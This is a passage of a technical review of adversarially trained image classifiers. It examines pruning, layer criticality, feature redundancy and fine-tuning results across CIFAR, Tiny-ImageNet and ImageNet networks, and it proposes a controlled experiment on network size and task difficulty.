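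Sparse networks also suffered less robust overfitting, which accounts for most of their advantage. Under AutoAttack, Flying Bird with a fifth of the weights scored 47.55% at its best, against 47.41% for the full network. By the end of training, Flying Bird had fallen to 43.57% and the full network to 41.59%. Stopping the full network's training at its best point would therefore give nearly the same robustness without removing any weights.

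Even the reduction in overfitting did not occur in every network. In the dense WRN-34-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 7.9 points between its peak and the end of training, compared with 8.1 points when Flying Bird was used with a tenth of the weights. That sparse network still had about 4.6 million weights, four times as many as the ResNet-18 with a tenth of its weights. This may have been enough for it to overfit as the dense network did.

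### Retesting with AutoAttack

Many of the original pruning results relied on PGD. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. When they retrained and retested the methods that had usable code under common conditions, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than comparable PGD figures in the original papers.

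The table gives their AutoAttack results (%) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP is a later method that learns how many weights to delete from each layer. The dense networks differ because each method uses its own training procedure.

| Method | Dense | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' method | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
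| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Magnitude pruning with layer quotas | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |

AutoAttack lowers the scores of dense and pruned networks alike, so most of the weights in a robust ResNet-18 can still be removed with a modest loss of robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues had found the same in VGG-16, where removing 95% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack.

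The benefit of sophisticated methods for choosing which weights to remove is less certain. Simply giving magnitude pruning a different quota for each layer raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points with 90% of the weights removed and by 6.9 points with 99% removed. At 90%, this brought it within about a point of HYDRA, which removes the same share from every layer. Wang and colleagues had found a similar effect in VGG-16, where pruning 90% of the weights across the whole network left 44.36% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 41.98% when every layer lost an equal share.

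Small differences between methods may be noise. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 pruned with Flying Bird scored 39.81% with 90% of its weights deleted and 47.43% with 95% deleted. More deletion is unlikely to have caused a gain of nearly eight points, so the training runs probably varied a lot.

The benchmark did not include small networks trained from scratch, so Ye and colleagues' evidence that pruning beats direct training still depends on PGD. So does the comparison between small dense and sparse networks.

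### Removable weights are not necessarily unused

Retraining makes it hard to tell whether a deleted weight was contributing anything. When Ye and colleagues deleted filters from adversarially trained ResNets without retraining, accuracy almost always fell to 10%, the level of guessing. With retraining, a ResNet-18 cut to half its width recovered to 46.4% robust accuracy, about three points below the original. The deleted filters had evidently contributed to the original network's accuracy, but the remaining filters could be retrained to make up most of the loss.

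A stricter test is to delete weights and leave the others unchanged. Sehwag and colleagues did this with HYDRA's search, removing half the weights of an adversarially trained VGG-16. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 51.9% to 51.4%, which looks like direct evidence that half the weights were redundant.

But the same search also worked on an ordinarily trained VGG-16, which had 0% robust accuracy. Deleting half of its weights, chosen by the search, raised this to 43.5%, again without changing the remaining weights. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore a form of training, and Kumar and colleagues' effective parameter count includes the information in that choice. The search may have built a new robust classifier from the available weights instead of finding the part that the original network was using.

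Chen and colleagues' random connections avoid this problem because they weren't selected using the data. They are good evidence that about 2 million weights are enough for the robust accuracy that adversarial training usually gets from a ResNet-18's 11 million. They can't show how the full network distributes its computation, since it may spread a task over 11 million weights even if 2 million would be enough.

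## Does adversarial training put more of the network to work?

Studies of how a full robust network uses its weights seem to conflict. Randomising a single layer changes the output more in networks trained against stronger attacks, which suggests that more of the network is in use. But the channels within a layer also become more alike, which suggests the opposite.

The main ImageNet studies on both sides took their robust ResNet-50s from a public collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, so the disagreement does not come from studying different networks. It more likely arises because adversarial training makes whole layers harder to replace while making the units inside them more repetitive.

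### Randomising single layers

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. They gave one layer at a time new random weights, drawn from the same distribution as its starting weights, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had measured the loss of accuracy after a similar reset. Gavrikov and colleagues instead compared the network's class probabilities before the change, p, with those after it, q:

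$$\text{criticality} = 1 - \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

This is the cosine distance, averaged over 10,000 pictures and three random draws. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and close to 1 if the network moves nearly all its probability to other classes. For example, if the probabilities of three classes change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the distance is 0.09, although the predicted class is the same. If they change instead to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the distance is 0.89.

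Average criticality rose with the training budget, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the increase was in the first two of the four stages. The third stage rose slightly, and the fourth changed little or fell. (The paper's abstract implies the opposite pattern, but its detailed results do not support that.)

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that networks use more of their capacity when they train against stronger attacks. This holds if capacity is counted in layers, but not necessarily if it is counted in parameters, because layers differ in size. The first two stages of a ResNet-50 contain 23 of its 54 convolutional and linear layers but only about 6% of the weights in those 54 layers, while the fourth stage contains about 58%.

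Lower confidence, which is common in adversarially trained networks, could also explain part of the increase. Suppose a network's scores for two classes differ by 6, and randomising a layer reduces the difference to 4. The probability of the preferred class falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, and the cosine distance is about 0.0001. If the scores differ by 1, the same shift of 2 reverses the prediction, and the distance is 0.35. But lower confidence alone would probably have raised criticality in the fourth stage too.

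High criticality is not specific to robust networks either. The highest average came from networks trained with PixMix, which mixes complex patterns into the training pictures but does not use adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and colleagues ran all their tests on unaltered pictures, so they measured how much each layer matters for ordinary predictions, not for robust accuracy.

The results may also depend on the architecture. Each ResNet-50 block has a layer of 3 × 3 filters between two layers of 1 × 1 filters, which only mix channels. The 1 × 1 layers tended to be more critical. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) found that trained 1 × 1 layers can combine random 3 × 3 filters into useful ones, which may explain this. When they trained ImageNet networks with 1 × 1 layers in this position and froze the larger filters at random values, accuracy fell by only 3 to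 8 points. In ResNet-18, which lacks these layers, it fell by 35 points, so the pattern in ResNet-50 may not apply to the ResNet-18s and WideResNets used in most robustness experiments.

### Near-duplicate feature maps

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) compared the feature maps that each image produced at the output of a block and grouped those with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A map counts as redundant if its group has at least one other member. The number of groups is the "effective" number of active channels, so a block whose 64 active maps form 40 groups has 40 effective channels.

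Carletti and colleagues tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and ResNet-50s, wider ResNet-50s and VGG-16s on ImageNet only. In their graphs, the number of redundant maps rose with the training budget, most clearly in the larger networks. They concluded that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity.

However, their measure can count unrelated maps as duplicates. Two maps with values (4, 6, 4, 6) and (4, 4, 6, 6) at four positions have zero correlation, but their cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, because all the values are positive and fairly close together. Robust networks also had more maps that were positive almost everywhere on every picture, so some of the apparent duplication could come from this denser activity. Subtracting each map's average before comparing the maps would avoid the problem.

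Two channels can also look alike on one image but not on another. Casper and colleagues' test for redundant units is stricter in this respect because it compares activity across a whole dataset.

Carletti and colleagues found another kind of unused capacity by retraining only the final classifier on unaltered images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised standard accuracy from 59.25% to 67.69% but lowered robust accuracy from 22.85% to 8.71%. The earlier layers evidently carried useful information that the robust classifier had mostly left unused, but the network could not use it to improve standard accuracy without losing much of its robustness.

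### Random subsets of units

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested whether a random subset of a layer's units could stand in for the whole layer. They mainly studied the 2,048 units just before the final classifier of a ResNet-50. With each subset, they did two things:

- **Comparing responses:** They used CKA, the similarity score from Nguyen and colleagues' work on layers, to compare the subset with the full layer.
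- **Testing on new tasks:** They trained a linear classifier on the subset to recognise pictures from other datasets, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier using all the units.

In the adversarially trained network, a random 10% of the units had a CKA score above 0.9 with the full layer. Two separate random samples of 10% scored about 0.8 with each other, whereas the ordinarily trained network needed samples of about 20% for a similar score. Results varied little between random draws, so the redundancy was spread throughout the layer, which Nanda and colleagues call "diffused redundancy".

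The new tasks were a harder test. The ordinary ResNet-50 could lose 90% of the layer's units on CIFAR-10 and still keep at least nine-tenths of the full layer's accuracy. It could lose only 50% of them on CIFAR-100 and only 20% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The adversarially trained network could lose more units than the ordinary one on all four new datasets.

Adversarial training was probably not the only difference between the two ResNet-50s in that comparison. The ordinary one came from a different source and had 80.07% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.81% for the ordinary network in Salman's collection. But Nanda and colleagues saw the same trend in other architectures, including a wider ResNet-50 whose ordinary and adversarially trained versions both came from Salman's collection. Different training recipes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

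The accuracy results are also more reliable than the CKA scores, which a few dominant signals can inflate, as Nguyen and colleagues showed. However, neither test measured robust accuracy, so a random tenth of the units may be enough to recognise unaltered pictures but not to resist an attack.

Redundancy fell as the final hidden layer became narrower, with a larger share of its units needed to closely match the full layer's accuracy. When the layer had only eight units, about 90% or more of them were needed.

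### More varied filters

The filters seem to support the view that adversarial training uses more of the network. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with those of ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation between filters in the ordinary networks, while the variation in the robust ones was spread more evenly over several patterns. Robust networks also had fewer filters with weights near zero, and the sets of filters that produce different channels overlapped less.

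The first layer was an exception. In almost all the robust networks, many of its filters only computed a weighted sum of the colour channels, which can remove small perturbations when combined with the ReLU.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training is demanding enough to use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The evidence is weakest on ImageNet, the dataset the other studies mostly used. The difference between the filter distributions of robust and ordinary networks, where 0 means identical, was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were also smaller, with an average of 2 million filters compared with about 9 million, so the dataset may not be the cause of the smaller difference.

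Different filters can still produce identical feature maps. Suppose two input channels carry the same map A. One output channel applies filter f to the first and g to the second, and another applies g to the first and f to the second. Both compute f ∗ A + g ∗ A, so their outputs are identical even if f and g are completely different.

### How a layer can be necessary and repetitive

Layer randomisation and the tests for duplicates also measure different things, so a layer can be indispensable even when most of its units are duplicates. Suppose a layer has 100 units in ten groups of ten, and every unit in a group carries the same signal. Randomising the layer destroys all ten signals. But a random 30 units have about a 98% chance of including at least one from any given group, so a new classifier could recover nearly all the information from them.

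That example shows only that both findings can be true. In the experiments, Salman's robust ResNet-50s had higher average criticality and more near-duplicate maps than ordinary ones, subject to the doubts about each measure. We don't know whether the same layers changed in both ways, because none of the studies compared the two measures layer by layer. The findings conflict little at the end of the network, because the fourth stage did not become more critical, and its output is the layer in which Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy.

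Further support comes from counts of distinct features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into simpler features. They then calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6.

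In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features in the early layers by up to half. If early layers also become more critical in this network, as they did in ResNet-50, the network would depend more on layers that represent fewer features. But the number in the late layers rose up to fourfold, which is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' results. The difference may come from the task, since Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks and narrower networks shifted the effect towards fewer features. They also trained with perturbation budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, far above the usual 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

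Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training can reduce the number of distinct features because it drops those that an attacker can easily disrupt. His toy network had to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 hidden units. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and seventty were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. This is unsurprising, because the attack's total size is about 1, much larger than any weak feature. It is still a conjecture that the same happens in image classifiers.

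A measure based on parameters also suggests that robust networks use less of their capacity. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) estimated how many independent directions in weight space the data determine. They summed λ/(λ + z) over all directions, where λ is the curvature of the loss in each direction and z is a constant. With z = 1, curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about two effective dimensions. In ResNet-18 and two WideResNets, adversarial training nearly always lowered this total. Adding AWP, which trains the network to withstand harmful weight changes, lowered it by 19% to 24% on average. But as with CURE's gradient scores, a low value does not mean that the network has weights it could do without.

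### Does duplication make a network more robust?

Carletti and colleagues suggest that duplication may itself help, as repetition does in error-correcting codes. However, exact copies cannot help against an attack on the input, because an attack that shifts one copy by 0.5 shifts every copy, and therefore their average, by the same amount.

Near-duplicates could help if their weaknesses differ. Suppose each of n linear units responds to the input along a shared direction of length a plus a private direction of length b, with all these directions at right angles. The most that an ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift their average is

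$$\epsilon\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/n}$$

With a = 1 and b = 2, the maximum shift is 2.24ε for one unit and half that, 1.12ε, for sixteen, while the shared signal stays intact. Adding more units can never bring the maximum shift below ε, because the attacker can always target the shared direction. It is unknown whether near-duplicates in trained networks have such different weaknesses.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, changed the relationships between units directly by forcing a layer's activity to depend on a small number of signals. This makes many units redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense. The networks became more robust without adversarial training, although they were tested before AutoAttack was released.

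Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, made units keep a fixed, learned pattern of joint activity. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, this raised accuracy under a perturbation of 0.1 from 7.7% to 12.7% without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the method did worse than an ordinary network under a perturbation of 0.3 (35.1% against 42.4%). These results are only indirect evidence about duplication, because a fixed pattern of activity is not the same thing.

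Robustness does not seem to require much redundancy. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a method that improves robustness by keeping each layer's weights close to orthogonal. In two upper layers, the data occupied about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions. With another training method that also improved robustness, the data occupied only 0.4%.

A direct test would be to discourage duplication during adversarial training and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Duplication may be hard to discourage, though. When Nanda and colleagues penalised correlations between units in ordinary training, diffused redundancy hardly changed.

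## Does spare capacity grow with network size and shrink on harder tasks?

Evidence is mixed on whether spare capacity grows with network size and shrinks on harder tasks. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 has less redundant capacity than ResNet-34 and WRN-34-10, and that redundancy falls as the classification task becomes more complex. Both trends are plausible, since a larger network should have more capacity left over and a harder task should use more of it. But their own results only partly fit the pattern, and other studies support it on some networks and datasets but not on others.

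In one sentence of the main text, Zhu and colleagues write the opposite, that the proportion of non-robust-critical layers increases as networks get smaller and tasks get harder. This is almost certainly a slip, because they explain that simpler tasks need less capacity and so leave more layers non-critical, which implies that the proportion falls on harder tasks.

The direct evidence for the claim is MRC plots for five of the nine combinations of network and dataset. ResNet-18 appears on all three datasets, ResNet-34 only on CIFAR-100, and WRN-34-10 only on Tiny-ImageNet. The plots therefore compare tasks for only one network and don't compare network sizes on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues set no MRC threshold below which a layer counts as non-critical, so the "proportion" of non-critical layers is a judgement by eye.

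### RiFT's gains across networks and datasets

RiFT, which uses unaltered pictures to retrain the layer with the lowest MRC, gives a complete set of results. The table shows how many percentage points of standard accuracy each network gained with almost no change in robust accuracy under PGD. The figures in brackets are the share of the network's errors on unaltered pictures that the retraining removed.

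| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.98 (10.7%) | 1.64 (3.8%) | 1.51 (3.0%) |
| ResNet-34 | 1.18 (7.5%) | 2.21 (5.3%) | 1.58 (3.2%) |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.48 (3.8%) | 2.21 (5.9%) | 2.53 (5.4%) |

If a larger gain means more spare capacity, the gains should fall from left to right, as the tasks get harder. They do only for ResNet-18, and its last drop, from 1.64 to 1.51, could be noise because results varied by up to 0.2 points between training runs. WRN-34-10 gained about five times as much on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

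The gains should also rise from top to bottom. They do on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 up to ResNet-34, but they fall steeply on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the three datasets, the networks gained 1.71, 1.66 and 1.74 points, which are almost the same.

The shares in brackets fit the claim better. Both ResNets removed a smaller share of their errors on each harder dataset, and on the two harder datasets the larger networks removed a larger share. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger networks still removed a smaller share, the opposite of the prediction. Neither scale is clearly the right one, because some errors on Tiny-ImageNet are probably impossible for any of these networks to remove.

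Even ResNet-18's decline depends on the training method. When Zhu and colleagues used four other adversarial training methods, its gain was at least as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. It went from 0.33 to 0.34 points with TRADES, from 0.37 to 0.96 with MART, from 0.39 to 2.04 with AWP and from 1.45 to 2.80 with SCORE. As a share of errors, the gain fell with TRADES and SCORE but rose with MART and AWP.

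### Did the largest network have less to regain?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that WRN-34-10 gained little on CIFAR-10 because adversarial training had only slightly reduced its standard accuracy. That accuracy was about 87%, compared with about 95% after ordinary training.

The size of the accuracy loss explains only part of WRN-34-10's small gain. That network recovered 0.48 of the 7.6 points it had lost to adversarial training, or 6.3%. If the size of the loss were the full explanation, the other networks would have recovered a similar share. ResNet-18 gained 1.98 points, so its loss would have to be 31 points, which implies an accuracy of 113% under ordinary training. The same calculation gives 103% for ResNet-34. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so both smaller networks must have recovered a larger share of their losses.

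The share of lost accuracy recovered also seems to rise with task difficulty. Zhu and colleagues do not report WRN-34-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ordinary training, but Nguyen and colleagues' widest ResNets reached about 80%. If WRN-34-10 would do about as well, adversarial training lowered its accuracy by roughly 18 points, and it recovered 12% of that loss, twice the share on CIFAR-10.

The explanation also weakens the case for using RiFT's gain to measure spare capacity. If the gain depends on how much accuracy there is to recover, a large gain on a hard dataset may reflect a large loss of accuracy, and a network with plenty of spare capacity may gain little because it has little to fix.

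### Why the datasets are hard to compare

MRC is a rise in cross-entropy loss, and the scale of this loss depends on the number of classes. A network that spreads its probability evenly over K classes has a loss of ln K, which is 2.30 for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 4.61 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5.30 for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 under attack, its loss is 0.69. If damage to one layer then reduces the network to guessing evenly, the loss rises by 1.61 on CIFAR-10, 3.91 on CIFAR-100 and 4.61 on Tiny-ImageNet. The layer is equally essential in each case, but its MRC is more than twice as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Some of the increase in MRC on harder tasks could therefore come from the number of classes alone.

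Falls in robust accuracy have the opposite bias, because they cannot exceed the accuracy a network starts with. ResNet-18 starts with a robust accuracy of 53.63% on CIFAR-10 but only 23.28% on Tiny-ImageNet. The 2.86-point fall for a low-MRC layer on CIFAR-10 is 5% of the network's starting robust accuracy, and the same fall on Tiny-ImageNet would be 12%. The share of robust accuracy lost is a fairer measure than percentage points or loss.

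The amount of data also varies. CIFAR-100 has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many images in total as either, and its images have four times as many pixels.

Having more classes does not always make robustness harder to learn. *Feature Averaging* (2024) compares ResNet-18s trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with either ten labels or two. On the same two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust. Finer labels may lead a network to learn more specific features, in which case the number of classes is a poor measure of task difficulty.

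A larger perturbation budget makes a task harder without changing the images or labels. Zhu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 throughout, but Gavrikov and colleagues found that average layer criticality rose with the budget, which fits the claim that spare capacity shrinks on harder tasks.

### Why the networks are hard to compare

The step from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 adds depth, and the step from ResNet-34 to WRN-34-10 adds mostly width. Each step roughly doubles the parameter count, from 11 to 21 to 46 million. The whole increase in RiFT's gain came with the extra depth on CIFAR-100, while nearly all of it came with the extra width on Tiny-ImageNet. One network per step is too few to tell whether the datasets really differ in this way.

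Depth also affects RiFT's choice of layer, because RiFT retrains the layer with the lowest MRC and a deeper network has more layers to choose from. The lowest of 34 values will usually be lower than the lowest of 18, even if the layers are equally redundant on average. RiFT also retrains only that one layer, so the gain is a poor measure of the network's total spare capacity.

Zhu and colleagues had to adjust the fine-tuning learning rate for each network and dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point could come from how well they tuned it.

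### Pruned networks on six datasets

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024). They trained a WideResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on unaltered images, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the structure by deleting the smallest filters or their equivalents, and then adversarially trained the remaining network for three epochs. For comparison, they adversarially trained unpruned networks for 20 epochs.

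The table gives robust accuracy (%) for the WideResNet at 8/255, followed by the share of robust accuracy that each network lost when pruning increased from 20% to 80%.

| Dataset | Unpruned | 20% pruned | 80% pruned | Share lost, WideResNet | Share lost, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.24 | 92.14 | 91.82 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.44 | 11.53 | 9.56 | 17% | 12% |
| SVHN | 38.37 | 36.77 | 35.46 | 4% | 18% |
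| CIFAR-10 | 15.89 | 20.78 | 15.65 | 25% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.00 | 7.82 | 4.98 | 36% | 41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.22 | 9.38 | 7.47 | 20% | 17% |

The unpruned networks are not a usable baseline, so although pruning seems to improve on them more as tasks get harder, this is not good evidence against the claim. On Tiny-ImageNet, the unpruned WideResNet's robust accuracy was less than half the 0.5% expected from random guessing, whereas Zhu and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18 reached 23.28% under PGD. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training was suboptimal on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The Fashion-MNIST result is also suspicious, because a small eight-layer network in the same study reached 82.51%, although probably under a weaker attack.

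The last two columns avoid this problem because they compare networks with the same short adversarial training. They give the claim some support, since both networks lost the least from heavier pruning on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-100. But both lost less on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although Tiny-ImageNet is the hardest task. Measured in points instead of shares, the WideResNet lost more on CIFAR-10 (5.1) than on CIFAR-100 (2.8) or Tiny-ImageNet (1.9).

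These figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of four to five points for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The main text and the appendix give different figures for the last three datasets. For example, the standard accuracy of the ordinarily trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 is 86.48% in the main text and 68.63% in the appendix. The table here uses the appendix figures, which cover the full range of pruning levels. The networks learned robustness only after pruning, so the experiment tested how robust a pruned network can become, not how much of a robust network is spare.

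### Removing half of the remaining weights

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used better-trained networks in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*. They compared three ways of making sparse robust networks: HYDRA, which searches for the least harmful deletions; MAD, which chooses deletions using the curvature of the adversarial loss; and their own method, TSCNC, which also keeps the remaining weights small.

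Feng and colleagues' result tables don't include unpruned networks, so we can't use them to calculate the total accuracy lost to pruning. But going from 90% to 95% sparsity removes half of the remaining weights, and the robust accuracy lost at that step indicates how close each network is to running out of spare capacity. The table gives this loss as a share of the robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, calculated from their AutoAttack results.

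| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 5.5% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| MAD | 5.8% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| TSCNC | 6.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

For WRN-28-10, the step caused a much larger loss on the harder dataset with all three methods. This is some of the best support for the claim that spare capacity shrinks on harder tasks, since the network, the training and the total number of images are the same. The dataset made little difference for VGG-16, which lost 7% to 8% on Tiny-ImageNet, only slightly more than on the two CIFAR datasets.

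The effect of size depended on the dataset. WRN-28-10 has about 2.5 times as many parameters as VGG-16. On CIFAR-10 it lost a smaller share than VGG-16, as expected if it had more spare capacity. On CIFAR-100, however, it lost a larger share with every method.

Architecture may matter more than parameter count. ResNet-18 has fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet like WRN-28-10, it was much more sensitive on CIFAR-100. Its share lost under PGD rose from 2.8% to 13.0% with MAD and from 0.7% to 5.7% with TSCNC. ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 both have shortcuts, and VGG-16 does not.

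Comparisons within one architecture have fewer confounds. Sehwag and colleagues' tests of HYDRA on CIFAR-10 included two networks of the same depth, and the wider one's performance fell less when they removed 90% of its weights. They did not repeat the comparison on a harder dataset.

### Training a twentieth of a transformer

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Wang, Ding and Wang compared vision transformers that differ only in width. They started from networks trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures and ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. They selected the top 5% within the main layers, about 4% of the whole network. They then trained only those weights adversarially and left the rest at their original values.

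ViT-B and ViT-S both have 12 blocks, but ViT-B is twice as wide and has four times as many parameters. The table compares accuracy (%) after training all the weights with accuracy after training only the selected ones. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and dataset | Standard, all | Standard, selected | Robust, all | Robust, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 | 82.55 | 41.16 | 41.61 |
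| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 | 62.60 | 22.58 | 21.80 |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82 | 54.40 | 14.92 | 14.34 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 | 78.13 | 40.53 | 38.47 |

On CIFAR-10, freezing most of the weights lowered robust accuracy by about two points in the narrower network, ViT-S, but not in the wider one, ViT-B. ViT-B also had four times as many weights left to train. But when Wang and colleagues trained only 1% of its weights, about 0.6 million compared with 0.8 million in ViT-S, its robust accuracy was still 40.82%, a loss of only a third of a point. Width itself therefore seems to help here, although this compares only two networks.

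Task difficulty has a slight effect. Training all of ViT-B's weights instead of only the selected ones made it 0.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10, but 0.8 points more robust on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. The concentration of the gradient also barely changed, with the top 5% of weights accounting for 68% of the total gradient on CIFAR-10, 62% on CIFAR-100 and 64% on Tiny-ImageNet. If harder tasks used many more weights, one would expect that share to keep falling.

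Although much of the network could stay frozen during adversarial training, the network still needed those weights. In a ViT-B with all its weights trained adversarially, setting a random 5% of them to zero lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 39.48%, and setting a random 10% to zero lowered it to 32.18%.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Testing the claim properly would require changing one factor at a time. *Concave Certificates* (2026) did this in adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST images, comparing networks of two, four and six layers at a fixed width and networks of several widths at a fixed depth. But it measured only the gap between training and test accuracy, and MNIST is too easy to show much about the effect of task difficulty.

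WideResNets would suit a larger version of the experiment. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's networks include three widths at 40 layers (widening factors of 2, 4 and 8) and three depths at a widening factor of 10 (16, 22 and 28 layers). WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 have almost the same number of parameters, so comparing them would show whether the combination of depth and width matters apart from size.

The tasks could all come from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups of five, such as fish, flowers and trees. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used both sets of labels, and *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) trained robust networks on 20 classes taken from four of the groups. The number of classes, the pictures per class and the total cannot all vary independently, because the total is the product of the other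 two. Four tasks are enough to separate them:

| Task | Classes | Pictures per class | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| All classes, less data | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A fifth of the classes | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Broad groups as labels | 20 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The two tasks with 100 classes differ only in the amount of data. The two with 500 pictures per class differ in both the number of classes and the total data, so researchers would need to check the result against the two tasks with 10,000 pictures. Using the broad groups as labels keeps the pictures the same and changes only what the network has to tell apart. Researchers could also choose the 20 classes in two ways, one from each group or all from four groups, to see whether similar classes need more capacity than different ones. Repeating some runs at 4/255 and 8/255 would test the effect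 of the perturbation budget.

Each network should get the same number of weight updates, with the stopping point chosen on a separate validation set. Five runs per combination of network and task would be a sensible minimum. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.13, small enough to detect an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 points. Six networks, four tasks and five runs per combination require 120 adversarial training runs, and varying the budget would add more.

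The main measurement would be the largest share of weights that researchers can prune, with retraining, while the network keeps 95% of its original robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For RiFT, researchers should divide the accuracy gain by the accuracy lost to adversarial training, measured against an ordinarily trained copy of each network. They should also compare the low-MRC layer with random layers of similar size.

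In the simplest version of the claim, a task needs a fixed number of weights whatever the size of the network. If it needs 2 million, then 78% of WRN-40-4's 8.9 million weights are spare, as are 94% of WRN-40-8's 35.7 million. If a harder task needs 4 million, the spare shares fall to 55% and 89%, so difficulty should matter much less in the larger network. If the number of weights needed instead grew in proportion to the network, the spare share would be the same at every size, and the claim about size would be wrong.

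## Why can a wider network be less stable under attack?

A wider network usually classifies more images correctly, but its answers may also be easier for an attacker to change. Wu and colleagues found both effects in adversarially trained WideResNets. When they kept λ, the weight on the robustness penalty, fixed, doubling the width of an already wide network did not improve its robust accuracy under PGD attack. The added capacity looked redundant, but part of it became useful when they raised λ.

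### Correct answers and stable answers

A picture is robust if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. Standard accuracy measures the first condition. Wu and colleagues call the share of pictures that meet the second condition "perturbation stability". A stable prediction can be wrong, since an untrained network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable. Stability falls during training, and Wu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting mainly to this fall.

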